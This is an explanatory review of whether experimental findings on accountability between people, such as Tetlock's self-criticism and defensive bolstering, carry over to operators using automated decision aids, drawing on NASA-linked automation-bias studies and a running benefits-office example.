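# Whether accountability effects found between people carry over to people working with machines

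## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to someone. A doctor who knows that a review board may question her about her notes is accountable in this sense. Experiments show that people who expect to explain themselves often judge and decide differently from people who do not. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) covers 266 such experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, almost all of them about people dealing with other people.

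People now make many judgments with the help of machines. For example, an officer in a public agency who decides housing benefit claims may use a program that compares each application with tax and rent records. The program recommends paying or refusing, sometimes with a warning about a particular entry, but the officer makes the decision. If she knows that a supervisor may ask why she refused a claim, she might check the recommendation more carefully, as she might if it had come from a junior colleague. Researchers have not settled whether this happens or whether the program changes the situation so much that what psychologists learned about colleagues no longer applies.

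### Accountability and responsibility

Feeling accountable depends on expecting to be questioned, even if the questioning never happens. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research in management and psychology, describes felt accountability as a person's belief that an audience who matters to them may want an explanation of what they do and may evaluate it, with rewards or sanctions depending on the verdict. In the laboratory, the expected questioning can be quite mild. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made some subjects accountable by telling them that they would explain their political opinions to another subject, on tape.

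Accountability is a state of mind, so a written rule can fail to produce it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report an example in *Automation Bias*, where pilots of computerized aircraft flew simulated flights. The accountability the experimenters imposed did not significantly affect the pilots' performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable did more checking. That second result is a correlation found after the fact, so it may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

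Responsibility differs from accountability, though everyday English uses the two words interchangeably. It means having a duty, or being a cause of an outcome, whether or not anyone asks for a justification. The officer has a duty to decide claims according to the rules, and if a wrong refusal leads to an eviction, she is one of its causes. She is accountable only if she expects that someone, such as the supervisor or an appeal tribunal, may ask her about the refusal. Hall and colleagues note that several researchers require an outside audience for accountability, while others also count a person's own conscience as an audience. The narrower usage suits the question about machines better, because if people were always their own audience, replacing a human audience with a machine could hardly matter.

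Feeling responsible and being accountable can also differ in practice. An officer may feel less responsible for a refusal because the program recommended it, and still dread having to explain it to the supervisor.

The audience is the person, group or machine to whom she owes the justification. Under process accountability, she must justify how she made the decision, such as which documents she opened and why she believed the rent record over the claimant's letter. Under outcome accountability, she must answer for how her decisions turned out, for instance how many of her refusals the tribunal overturned.

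### Automation and the errors people make with it

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person did or could do. It includes cockpit alarms and AI agents that work through a queue of claims on their own. An automated aid is automation that alerts or advises a person who makes the final decision. The officer's program is an automated aid, but it would stop being one if the agency let it refuse claims without her.

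People can make two kinds of error when an aid is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. A writer makes one by relying on a spelling checker and sending a letter with "form" in place of "from". A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A driver makes one by following a navigation app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. In the benefits office, the officer makes an omission error if she pays a claim because the program displayed no warning, although the bank statement in the file shows a second income. She makes a commission error if she refuses a claim over a house that belongs to someone else with the same name, when comparing the dates of birth would have revealed the mistake.

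Both errors come from automation bias, which is using an aid's output as a substitute for checking other information. Mosier and colleagues described it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The opposite is verification, or checking the aid's output against other information before acting.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count a mistake as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was within the person's reach. If nothing in the file could have shown the officer that the house was not the claimant's, she was misinformed and not biased. They also exclude mistakes that people make under an unreasonable workload. They divide the remaining cases into a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the person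 sees it and follows the aid anyway. This distinction affects what we can expect accountability to do.

The errors were common in an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran for NASA, reported in *Automation*. She had 80 undergraduates perform simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. For six other events the aid recommended the wrong response, which students followed 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed a wrong recommendation.

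Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. This matters for any attempt to reduce automation bias through accountability, because people who ignored the aid would make no commission errors but would also lose its benefit.

Other experiments use numerical advice and measure the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Suppose the officer estimates an overpayment at $200, the program displays $300 and she settles on $250. She has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the program's figure.

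### Where the question came from

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the question in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), an article about systems that support decisions, many of them military. She worried that operators would come to feel that the computer was in charge and that they had little to answer for. Research on accountability seemed to offer a remedy, but Cummings noted that earlier studies concerned "human judgments about other humans" and left out automation, which made them less useful to designers. She knew of one attempt to study accountability with automation, an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, in which participants who had to justify themselves made fewer omission and commission errors.

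Thirteen years later, in the Arizona State University master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) still found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Both concerned people who supervise a machine, and Wilkins doubted that their results would hold for people who work alongside one. There was much more research on accountability between people, but Wilkins wrote that it was "unclear if this previous research directly pertains to today's human-automation systems".

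Both statements make the gap look a little wider than it was. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had tried accountability as a remedy ten years before Cummings wrote. Accounting researchers had also studied it, under the name "justification". The list of experiments that Aleksovska and colleagues published with their review includes a 1992 experiment by R. H. Ashton on justification and a "mechanical aid". *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001) compared decision-makers who justified nothing, every decision, or only their disagreements with the aid. Specialists in aviation and in auditing seem to have worked on similar problems without much contact. Still, these studies are few compared with 266, and the question remains open. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*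 (2026), a registered experiment on how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects people's reliance on it, is due to run until December 2027.

A related doubt is whether results from these experiments, whose participants are often students, apply to officials. At least one result is encouraging for the benefits office. In a study described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information, and accountability appeared to improve the regulators' judgment as well as the students'. But evidence that effects carry over from students to officials is only weak evidence that they carry over from working with colleagues to working with machines.

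### Three places for the machine

"Working with a machine" covers situations that have little in common as far as accountability goes. The machine can take the place of the adviser, the co-worker or the judge.

In the arrangement described so far, a machine advises the officer, but the supervisor, tribunal and claimant to whom she must justify that advice are all human. The only change is that the advice comes from a program instead of a colleague. The question is whether expecting to be questioned makes her check the program's recommendation more carefully, as it might with a colleague's.

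The machine can also share the work with the person. The agency might let the program settle the plain cases and leave the hard ones to her, or have it assess income while she assesses the household. The worry with this arrangement is diffusion of responsibility, or feeling less answerable because others share the task. People in groups often put in less effort than people working alone. Cummings thought it likely that a computer becomes another member of the group and that people can shift responsibility onto it as they do onto each other, but added that researchers understood this poorly. Wilkins's own experiment also used this arrangement, with students sharing the staff of a simulated hospital with a computer agent.

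Finally, the machine can be the audience that judges the officer. This happens when a program grades the reasons she writes for each decision and no person ever sees the grade. If a supervisor reads the grade, the officer still faces a human audience, and the program is closer to a messenger. Many real systems probably fall between these two cases, which makes them hard to learn from, because an officer who writes better reasons may be thinking of the program or of a manager who might one day open the log.

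Evidence about how people respond to a machine in one role does not establish how they respond to one in another. An officer could carefully check a program's advice because a tribunal might ask about it, but care little about a grade from a machine.

### The argument for transfer

Transfer means that an effect found between people also appears, in the same direction and for the same reason, when a machine takes one of these places. The case for expecting it rests on three premises:

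1. Accountability changes judgment through the audience that a person expects to face.
2. When a machine comes into the work, that audience is still human, or else people treat the machine in the audience's place as they would treat a human.
3. The errors that people make with machines are of the kind that accountability reduces.

If all three premises are true, the officer who expects questions should handle a program's recommendation more carefully, for the same reasons that people are more careful with each other. The argument is reasonable and none of its premises is obviously false, but none is well established.

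Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work dominates the field, proposed that accountability works through an expected audience. Tetlock and colleagues observe that people who cannot give an acceptable account of their conduct face censure, so they fit their thinking to whoever will hear the account. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, while those who don't know it prepare for objections. This explanation fails if something else in the experiments produces the effect, such as an authority figure in the room. Wilkins pointed out that in earlier studies the researcher had posed as an authority and stayed nearby. If the researcher's authority produced the effect, it might well also appear when people work with machines, but the audience would not be the cause.

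The premise that the audience is still human, or as good as human, looks safest where the machine only advises, because the person still answers to a human supervisor. It fails if human audiences judge reliance on a machine by a different standard, or if people do not care how a machine evaluates them. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite signs of a different standard in research where people penalize algorithms more than humans for the same kind of imperfection. They reason that accountability may widen this difference, because people who have to answer for a decision examine an adviser's faults more closely. An officer who shares this attitude, or expects it in the tribunal, might check a program more than she would check a colleague, or she might simply trust it less.

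When the judge is a machine, the premise depends on people's habit of treating computers as agents. Cummings's evidence of this habit is that pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about the flight computer, and that computer science students, in interviews, held computers partly responsible for errors. But the argument requires people to want the machine's good opinion, and they can be puzzled by a machine or blame it without wanting that. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that accountability helps only when people respect the audience. The pilots' remarks don't show whether anyone respects a grading program in the relevant way.

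Cummings likened automation bias to the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns first, which accountability had reduced in one of Tetlock's experiments. The two are similar because an aid's recommendation often comes first and people often stop there. But a first impression is not especially likely to be right, whereas the aid in Skitka's flights usually was, so some reliance on it was sensible.

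The cause of the bias is also disputed. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations, that people lean on the aid to save mental effort and that they trust it more than its record warrants. If people are saving effort, accountability ought to help, because people who expect questions tend to work harder at their judgments. That reasoning fails to the extent that overtrust is the cause. An officer who has read the contrary evidence and still believes the program may respond to the prospect of questions by preparing a better defense of the same wrong decision.

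Accountability could even make matters worse. Hall and colleagues report Tetlock's proposal that people who answer to an audience with known preferences often settle for the option that is easiest to defend. If the officer thinks her managers bought the program because they want it followed, she can easily defend agreeing with it, but she has to write a memo if she disagrees.

### How much would have to carry over

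Claims that accountability "works" with machines can mean different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers follow 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations from a junior colleague, and that expecting a supervisor to question them lowers this to 30. Now suppose a program replaces the colleague.

The weakest claim is that the effect has the same direction, so that officers who expect questions follow fewer wrong recommendations from the program than officers who do not, whether the drop is from 40 to 20 or from 40 to 38. A stronger claim is that the effect also has the same size, so that the drop is again ten. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) defines an effect that keeps its direction across settings as having sign-congruent external validity, and one that also keeps its size as having exact external validity. Slough and Tyson also show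 that two studies can be used to test either only if they make the same comparison and measure the result in the same way. That condition is hard to meet in this literature, since an experiment on impressions of a stranger and an experiment on missed gauge readings differ in both the comparison and the measure.

Between people, accountability improves judgment only under some conditions, and Tetlock told Government Executive that most forms of it do no good. He said it helps when people learn before they decide that they will answer to a respected audience whose views they do not know, and when they also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If the effect with a program has the same limits, it should shrink or vanish when the officer hears of the questioning only after she has refused the claim. If it were just as strong in that case, there would be reason to suspect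 that something else had produced it, even though it was in the expected direction.

The last claim is that the mechanism is the same. Officers could reduce the number of wrong recommendations they follow from 40 to 30 by anticipating a supervisor's objections and opening the file to answer them, which would be the same mechanism as between people. They could also do it by distrusting everything the program recommends. The number of wrong recommendations followed would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how many documents the officers opened and how many correct recommendations they rejected.

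These claims can't be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. The same mechanism could produce a much smaller effect where the program is rarely wrong, and a different mechanism could produce an effect of the same size. Which claim matters depends on how the finding will be used. An agency deciding whether to make its officers justify refusals under its present program can do a lot with the direction of the effect alone, provided it also counts the good recommendations its officers reject. It would need to know the mechanism to predict what will happen under the next program, or under one that grades the officers.

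## What accountability does when people answer to people

By the early 1980s psychologists had documented many errors in human judgment, largely by giving people problems to solve alone in a laboratory, where nobody would ask them to defend an answer. Tetlock thought this left out accountability, which affects nearly every decision made elsewhere. In a 1985 paper he proposed studying the decision-maker as a kind of politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of that paper, he assumed that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct and that they generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed, as many psychologists did at the time, that people avoid mental effort when they can.

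If all this is right, the effects of accountability should vary. People will look for the easiest way to win approval, which depends on who is asking, what that person already thinks, and whether the people answering have already taken a position.

### Experiments on three biases

In each of his early experiments, Tetlock tested whether expecting to justify themselves made people less prone to an error that psychologists had already described.

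In 1983 Tetlock tested the primacy effect, the tendency to give undue weight to what one reads first, by having subjects judge a legal case. Those who expected to justify their judgment remembered more of the evidence and did not show the effect. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability, that the bias shrank only if subjects heard about the justification before they began evaluating the evidence. Subjects who heard later also expected to justify themselves by the time they gave their judgment, so if accountability had only made people careful about what they said, it should have reduced their bias too. The subjects who heard early must have handled the evidence itself differently.

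People often attribute what others do to their character and overlook the pressures on them. For instance, readers tend to take an essay as the writer's real opinion even if the writer had little choice about which side to argue. In a 1985 experiment, accountable subjects paid more attention to the pressure on the writer and made this mistake less.

In 1987 Tetlock and Kim had subjects predict how other people had answered a personality test and say how confident they were. Accountable subjects had more realistic confidence. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) adds that these subjects' predictions were more accurate, and that more complex thinking accounted statistically for both improvements. Tetlock and colleagues report that making the task more important increased overconfidence, so trying harder does not seem to be the whole explanation.

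Tetlock and his collaborators ran all three experiments, but they cite similar results from three other research groups, so the findings do not depend on a single laboratory. In each experiment, however, a person who considers more of the evidence is likely to reach a better answer.

### Conforming, self-criticism and defense

Other researchers had found that accountability can also have bad effects. For example, negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent have more trouble reaching a compromise, probably because they want to look tough. Tetlock tried to explain both the good and bad effects by distinguishing three ways people cope with having to answer to someone.

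People who know what their audience thinks and have not yet committed to a position can easily win approval by agreeing. An officer who knows that her supervisor is strict about second incomes can be strict about them too. If she doesn't know the supervisor's views, she has to imagine what a critic might say and prepare for it, which Tetlock called preemptive self-criticism. Once she has announced a decision, however, changing her mind may make her look weak, so she puts her effort into finding reasons why she was right. Tetlock called this defensive bolstering.

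Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three predictions in a 1989 experiment. They asked 325 subjects for their views on affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, tuition fees at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some subjects learned that their answers would be confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another subject. The experimenters described this person as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or said nothing about the person's views. Some subjects wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and others marked their position first.

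Two coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how many sides of an issue a person recognizes and how far the person connects them. A subject who called capital punishment barbaric and left it there scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. The averages were:

| Whom subjects expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
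|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly made thinking more complex only when subjects did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. Even then, the average complexity score was about 2, between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. So "self-critical thinking" in this literature can be quite modest. It also isn't the same as accuracy, because questions like these have no agreed answer.

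Among subjects who took a position first, accountability had the opposite effect and made their thoughts simpler. Taking a position made no such difference to subjects who answered to nobody. The experimenters had told everyone about the coming conversation before anyone marked the scales, so late notice cannot explain the result. The effect seems to depend on both committing to a position and expecting to defend it. For the benefits officer, the order of the boxes on a form could therefore matter. If she has to enter her decision before her reasons, she may write a defense of it, whereas writing the reasons first might still change the decision.

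Subjects who knew their audience's views also shifted their own answers towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position averaged 4.80 if they answered to nobody, 5.48 if they expected to answer to a liberal and 4.36 if they expected to answer to a conservative. Subjects who took a position before writing anything down did not shift significantly, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform almost automatically. People seem to have moved closer to the audience's view by thinking through how it sees the issue, and some may have sincerely changed their minds. This kind of conformity is less cynical than telling the boss what she wants to hear, but it could be harder to detect.

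People also conform outside political discussions. Sluga cites research in which managers rated their staff too generously when they had to answer to those staff for the ratings. In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies simulated a meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasized information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This evidence is useful because the participants were professionals doing something close to their usual work.

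### When people become more self-critical

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In Sluga's summary of the review, the promising kind of accountability is one where people know, before they see the evidence and decide, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know.

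The timing of accountability matters because people can't easily look at evidence again as if it were new. A person who reads a file casually before learning that she will be asked about it has already formed an impression, and may have forgotten the details that would correct it. If she has also announced a decision, she has something to defend. The two problems often occur together at work, where managers tend to ask for explanations after something has gone wrong.

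Not knowing the audience's views matters because people then can't simply adopt them. This condition is hard to meet at work. A new officer might not know what her supervisor thinks about disputed rent records, but she will probably find out within a few weeks. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, object to the laboratory research on similar grounds. Experimenters usually keep their standards vague on purpose, whereas organizations have rules about what counts as a good procedure and teach them to newcomers. People who know the rules may follow them to look competent, even when the rules are poor.

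Wanting to please an audience leads people to make accurate judgments only if the audience wants accuracy. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that forecasters who answered to an audience that rewarded funny explanations would have a reason to write jokes, which would not improve their forecasts. The audience probably also has to be interested in how people reached their judgments, because otherwise people can prepare for its questions by guessing which answer it will like.

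The audience should also know enough to find fault. Tetlock and Boettger say that accountable people prepare for the objections a well-informed audience might raise. If the supervisor could not tell a good reason from a bad one, the officer would need only a plausible one.

The way the audience asks for an explanation may also matter. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters can politely ask subjects to explain their conclusions or tell them they must, and that changing one or two words may alter how subjects think the experimenter regards them. Research on control systems at work shows that people react badly to arrangements that depict them as lazy or incompetent. It is less certain how small changes in wording affect judgment itself, and Patil and colleagues say that researchers have not yet fully investigated this.

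### Where accountability does harm

Even when all these conditions hold, accountability can make judgments worse, because considering more information helps only if the information is useful. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, the tendency to give a useful fact less weight when it comes with useless ones.

In one experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. Some knew only that he studied 3 hours a week, and others only that he studied 31. Their predictions differed from the university's average by 0.58 grade points if they were unaccountable and by 0.62 if they were accountable, meaning that they expected an interview about their impressions. Other subjects also read facts such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he was cheerful, or that he had never dated anyone for more than two months.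 At least 80% of the people in a pretest had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades. The useless facts reduced the average difference from 0.58 to 0.32 among unaccountable subjects and from 0.62 to 0.11 among accountable subjects, so Robert's study hours hardly affected the accountable subjects' predictions any more.

The subjects' notes suggest how this happened. One accountable subject took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and thought this would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. Thinking harder about Robert led these subjects to the wrong conclusions.

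Tetlock and Boettger also tested a simpler explanation, that accountable people play safe and stay near the middle of the scale. They gave some subjects additional relevant facts that pointed the same way as the study hours. Accountable subjects then made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones, at 0.78 points from the average compared with 0.67. The dilution result was similar in a second task, in which subjects judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

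The subjects may have been reasonable to use the information, since people don't usually mention facts for no reason. The experimenters did say that subjects need not use it, but they also told accountable subjects that the interview would explore what types of information people use to form impressions, which might have sounded like a hint to use plenty. Each condition also had only ten subjects. The size of the effect in ordinary work is therefore uncertain, although its direction fits the other experiments, in which accountable people also used more of what they read.

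Accountability can also change which errors people make without making them better judges. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are spreading nuclear weapons from countries that are not. An analyst who dreads missing a guilty country will accuse more innocent ones. Pressure from superiors can raise or lower an analyst's threshold for accusing a country, but it can't help the analyst tell the two kinds of country apart when the evidence about them looks the same. Similarly, if the benefits officer pays fewer bad claims after her supervisor starts asking questions, she may just be refusing more claims, including good ones.

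Hall and colleagues list other harmful effects, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed staff evaluations. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. This is defensive bolstering with money at stake, which economists would call a failure to write off sunk costs.

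Accountability can also do harm later, by making people less likely to learn from a mistake. A pilot can learn from a close call by imagining how acting differently would have reduced the danger, but that involves admitting a mistake. In reports that experienced pilots had filed with NASA after real incidents, Morris and Moore found fewer of these self-critical thoughts among pilots who answered to superiors in an organization. These pilots may differ from others in many ways, so the reports alone don't prove much. But Morris and Moore also randomly assigned college students to different conditions of accountability in flight simulator experiments. Students who answered to superiors also had fewer of these thoughts, and they learned less.

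Their findings also point to a weakness in the rest of the evidence. Most accountability experiments last a single session, so a form of accountability that makes people careful during the session but slows their learning over the next year would look like a success.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

How people respond to a near failure may depend on what they have to answer for. Markman and Tetlock compared participants who answered for how they made investment decisions with those who answered only for the results. When an investment nearly failed, those who answered for the process were less satisfied with their decision and put less money into that investment afterwards. They seem to have treated the near failure as a warning, even though the investment had succeeded.

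Most laboratory research favors process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which people who answered for their process had confidence that better matched their accuracy, searched for information more thoroughly, and did better on tasks that need step-by-step analysis. But people who answered for outcomes did better on tasks that call for an overall impression, where analyzing each part separately is less useful. People who had to justify their procedures were also more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a third option that nobody should choose changes people's preference between the other two.

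In another exception, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that subjects held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues see this as a possible strength of outcome accountability, since it can lead people to go beyond inadequate procedures. But when a rule is about as good as anything available, people who try to beat it will usually do worse.

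Researchers disagree about why process accountability tends to work better than outcome accountability. One proposal is that answering for outcomes causes stress, because people can't fully control how things turn out. Sluga knows of only one study in this literature that measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Another proposal is that process accountability gives people guidance, but subjects in most of these experiments learned very little about what a good process would be. The explanation with the most support is that people who answer for their process think more slowly and deliberately, though the results conflict. An eye-tracking study found that people accountable for their process searched for more information, while an earlier experiment found no difference.

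Comparisons of process and outcome accountability are often unfair. In many experiments, subjects in the process condition expect an interview about their reasoning, while subjects in the outcome condition get a bonus for good results and never explain anything. An interview may also suggest to subjects that the experimenter values their opinion. Some of the advantage of process accountability may therefore come from having to give an explanation at all, or from feeling respected.

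Chang and colleagues ran a much longer and larger test as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over ten months, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received training in good forecasting practice. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for the quality of their process, for their accuracy, or for both equally. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters' ratings of their written reasons, and half from habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories.

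Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gives and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A 75% forecast for an event that then occurs scores 0.125, because it was off by 0.25 on the event happening and by 0.25 on it not happening. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the group that answered for outcomes scored 0.28, the group that answered for process scored 0.33 and the group that answered for both scored 0.30. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones.

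This is the best evidence that the laboratory results may not hold over longer periods. Chang and colleagues think that people who answer for outcomes are freer to experiment and find out what works. But the groups also differed in other ways. More of the process group dropped out. Among people who forecast alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. The outcome group also got better feedback, with an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed. Forecasters in the process group could see what had happened, but got their detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended. Better feedback might partly explain the growing gap in accuracy, in which case an organization could get much of the benefit by showing everyone their scores.

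Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. When other forecasters read reasons written by the process group, they changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for reasons written by the outcome group. About 85% of the changes improved accuracy, whichever group the writer came from. An agency that wants officers to learn from each other's files might accept slightly worse decisions in return for better explanations, at least for a while.

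The tournament offers weaker evidence on whether accountability is better than none. Forecasters with no accountability had a Brier score of 0.41, while a comparison group accountable for outcomes scored 0.28. The difference is large, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched and that the forecasters without accountability had no training. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters elsewhere in the tournament did as well as trained ones when they were accountable for outcomes. The forecasters without accountability also received no feedback, which might explain some of the gap.

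### Attempts to repeat the findings

The clearest failure to replicate concerns sunk costs. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into losing projects, and found that evaluating people on their decision process instead of the outcome was among the most effective. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the study in 2021, matching the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and found no effect of accountability. They also found no effect in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their work as the only replication attempt.

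Attempts to replicate an older finding about sunk costs have also had mixed results. In 1976 Staw reported that people invest more in a failing course of action if they were personally responsible for choosing it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records one failed and one mixed replication, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Staw's experiment was about responsibility, so these results do not directly test what happens when people expect to justify themselves. They still weaken the broader idea that people defend their past investments more stubbornly the more those investments reflect on them.

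Few other findings have had a test of this kind. Sluga notes that research on process and outcome accountability has almost no independent replications, and the dissertation includes an experiment on how accurately people learn to make judgments from several clues at once, meant to help fill that gap. The later evidence for Tetlock's work on biases comes mainly from new experiments on related errors. Sluga cites studies of whether accountability keeps auditors and salespeople from distorting new information to suit the option they already prefer, and studies of negotiators and of groups that share information. Most of these studies report that accountability helps. They are encouraging because they test the idea on new tasks and with professionals, but journals may be more likely to publish such experiments when they succeed.

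A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could show how large the effects usually are and whether unpublished studies that found no effect are likely to change the conclusions. Patil and colleagues mentioned one in progress in 2014, and Chang and colleagues still listed one as in preparation in 2017. Without a pooled estimate, claims about the direction of these effects are easier to defend than claims about their size.

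### Candidates for transfer

The claim that process accountability is better than outcome accountability is too unsettled to test for transfer, because the answer between people seems to depend on the task, the feedback and how long the work lasts. The claim that process accountability stops people from throwing good money after bad should also wait until someone can show it reliably between people. The reduced learning that Morris and Moore found is plausible and important, but it needs independent confirmation. Four claims have better support, and the first has the most varied evidence behind it:

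1. People who know their audience's view, and have not yet committed themselves, tend to move towards that view.
2. People consider more of the evidence, and more sides of a question, if they learn before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify their judgment to an audience whose views they do not know.
3. This extra thought improves judgment when people would otherwise overlook relevant evidence, and can worsen it when much of the information is irrelevant.
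4. People who have already taken a position and expect to justify it look for reasons to support it more than for reasons to doubt it.

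## Operators who must answer for their use of an automated aid

Between people, thinking harder helps when someone would otherwise overlook relevant evidence. People using an automated aid often overlook such evidence because they don't look at an available gauge or document that contradicts the aid. Accountability should therefore be more likely to help here than it was with predictions about Robert's grades, where accountable subjects thought harder about facts that were mostly useless.

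Few experiments have tested operators who must answer for their use of an automated aid. Most come from a group of psychologists around Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. The group was already writing about the subject when *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) appeared as a single page in a conference's proceedings.

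### How much there is to gain

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the simulated flights described earlier, in which students with an aid often missed events that it failed to announce and usually followed its wrong recommendations. The study counted any reaction to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it, so students who missed an event had overlooked it completely.

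In their summary, Skitka and colleagues stress that students without the aid outperformed students with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the flights as a whole. Skitka's report to NASA has enough detail to estimate how students with the aid would have scored if they had used it differently. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events. They would have reached 95 if they had caught every one of the aid's failures and kept its help on everything else. If they had ignored it, they would presumably have reached about 84, like the students who never had it.

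Accountability could therefore add about six correct responses or take away about five. A researcher who counted only omission and commission errors couldn't tell which had happened.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also reported trying as hard as the students without the aid did. So the typical error probably came from a student who knew the aid could be wrong and felt she was doing her best.

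A better clue comes from the students' answers after the flights, when Skitka asked how far they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The students may just have been describing what they had done. But if people do hand their duty to watch the gauges to a machine, it is natural to try making them expect questions about it.

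### Answering for accuracy, speed or tracking

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 people who were not pilots perform a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They told a control group that nobody was recording its performance. Each of the other four groups expected to have to justify a different aspect of its work: its overall performance, the accuracy of its responses, their speed, or how well it tracked the target.

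Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the automated aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for speed or tracking did not help.

A general feeling of being watched can't explain why some accountable groups caught more of the aid's mistakes than the control group did. Besides not being accountable, members of the control group believed that no record of their flights existed. If every accountable group had improved, the recording alone might have been the reason. The presence of a researcher might also have been, and Wilkins suspected it of causing part of the effect in these studies. But people who answered for speed or tracking were in the same laboratory and also expected someone to judge their performance, and they did no better than the control group at catching the aid's mistakes.

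Holding operators accountable for speed or tracking gave them no reason to read the gauges. The quickest way to respond to an event is to follow the aid's recommendation as soon as it appears, and the best way to track a moving target is to keep looking at it. If the benefits officer's manager mainly asks how many claims she closes in a day, she is accountable, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that she will check the program's recommendations.

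The result fits how accountability works between people, who shift towards whatever they think their audience will reward. It fits less well with the usual laboratory finding that process accountability works better than outcome accountability, because accuracy is closer to an outcome than to a process. On this task, however, outcome and process are hard to separate, because the gauges were more reliable than the aid and anyone who wanted to be accurate only had to read them. An officer deciding whether a landlord's letter is genuine has no such gauge, so answering for accuracy might help her less.

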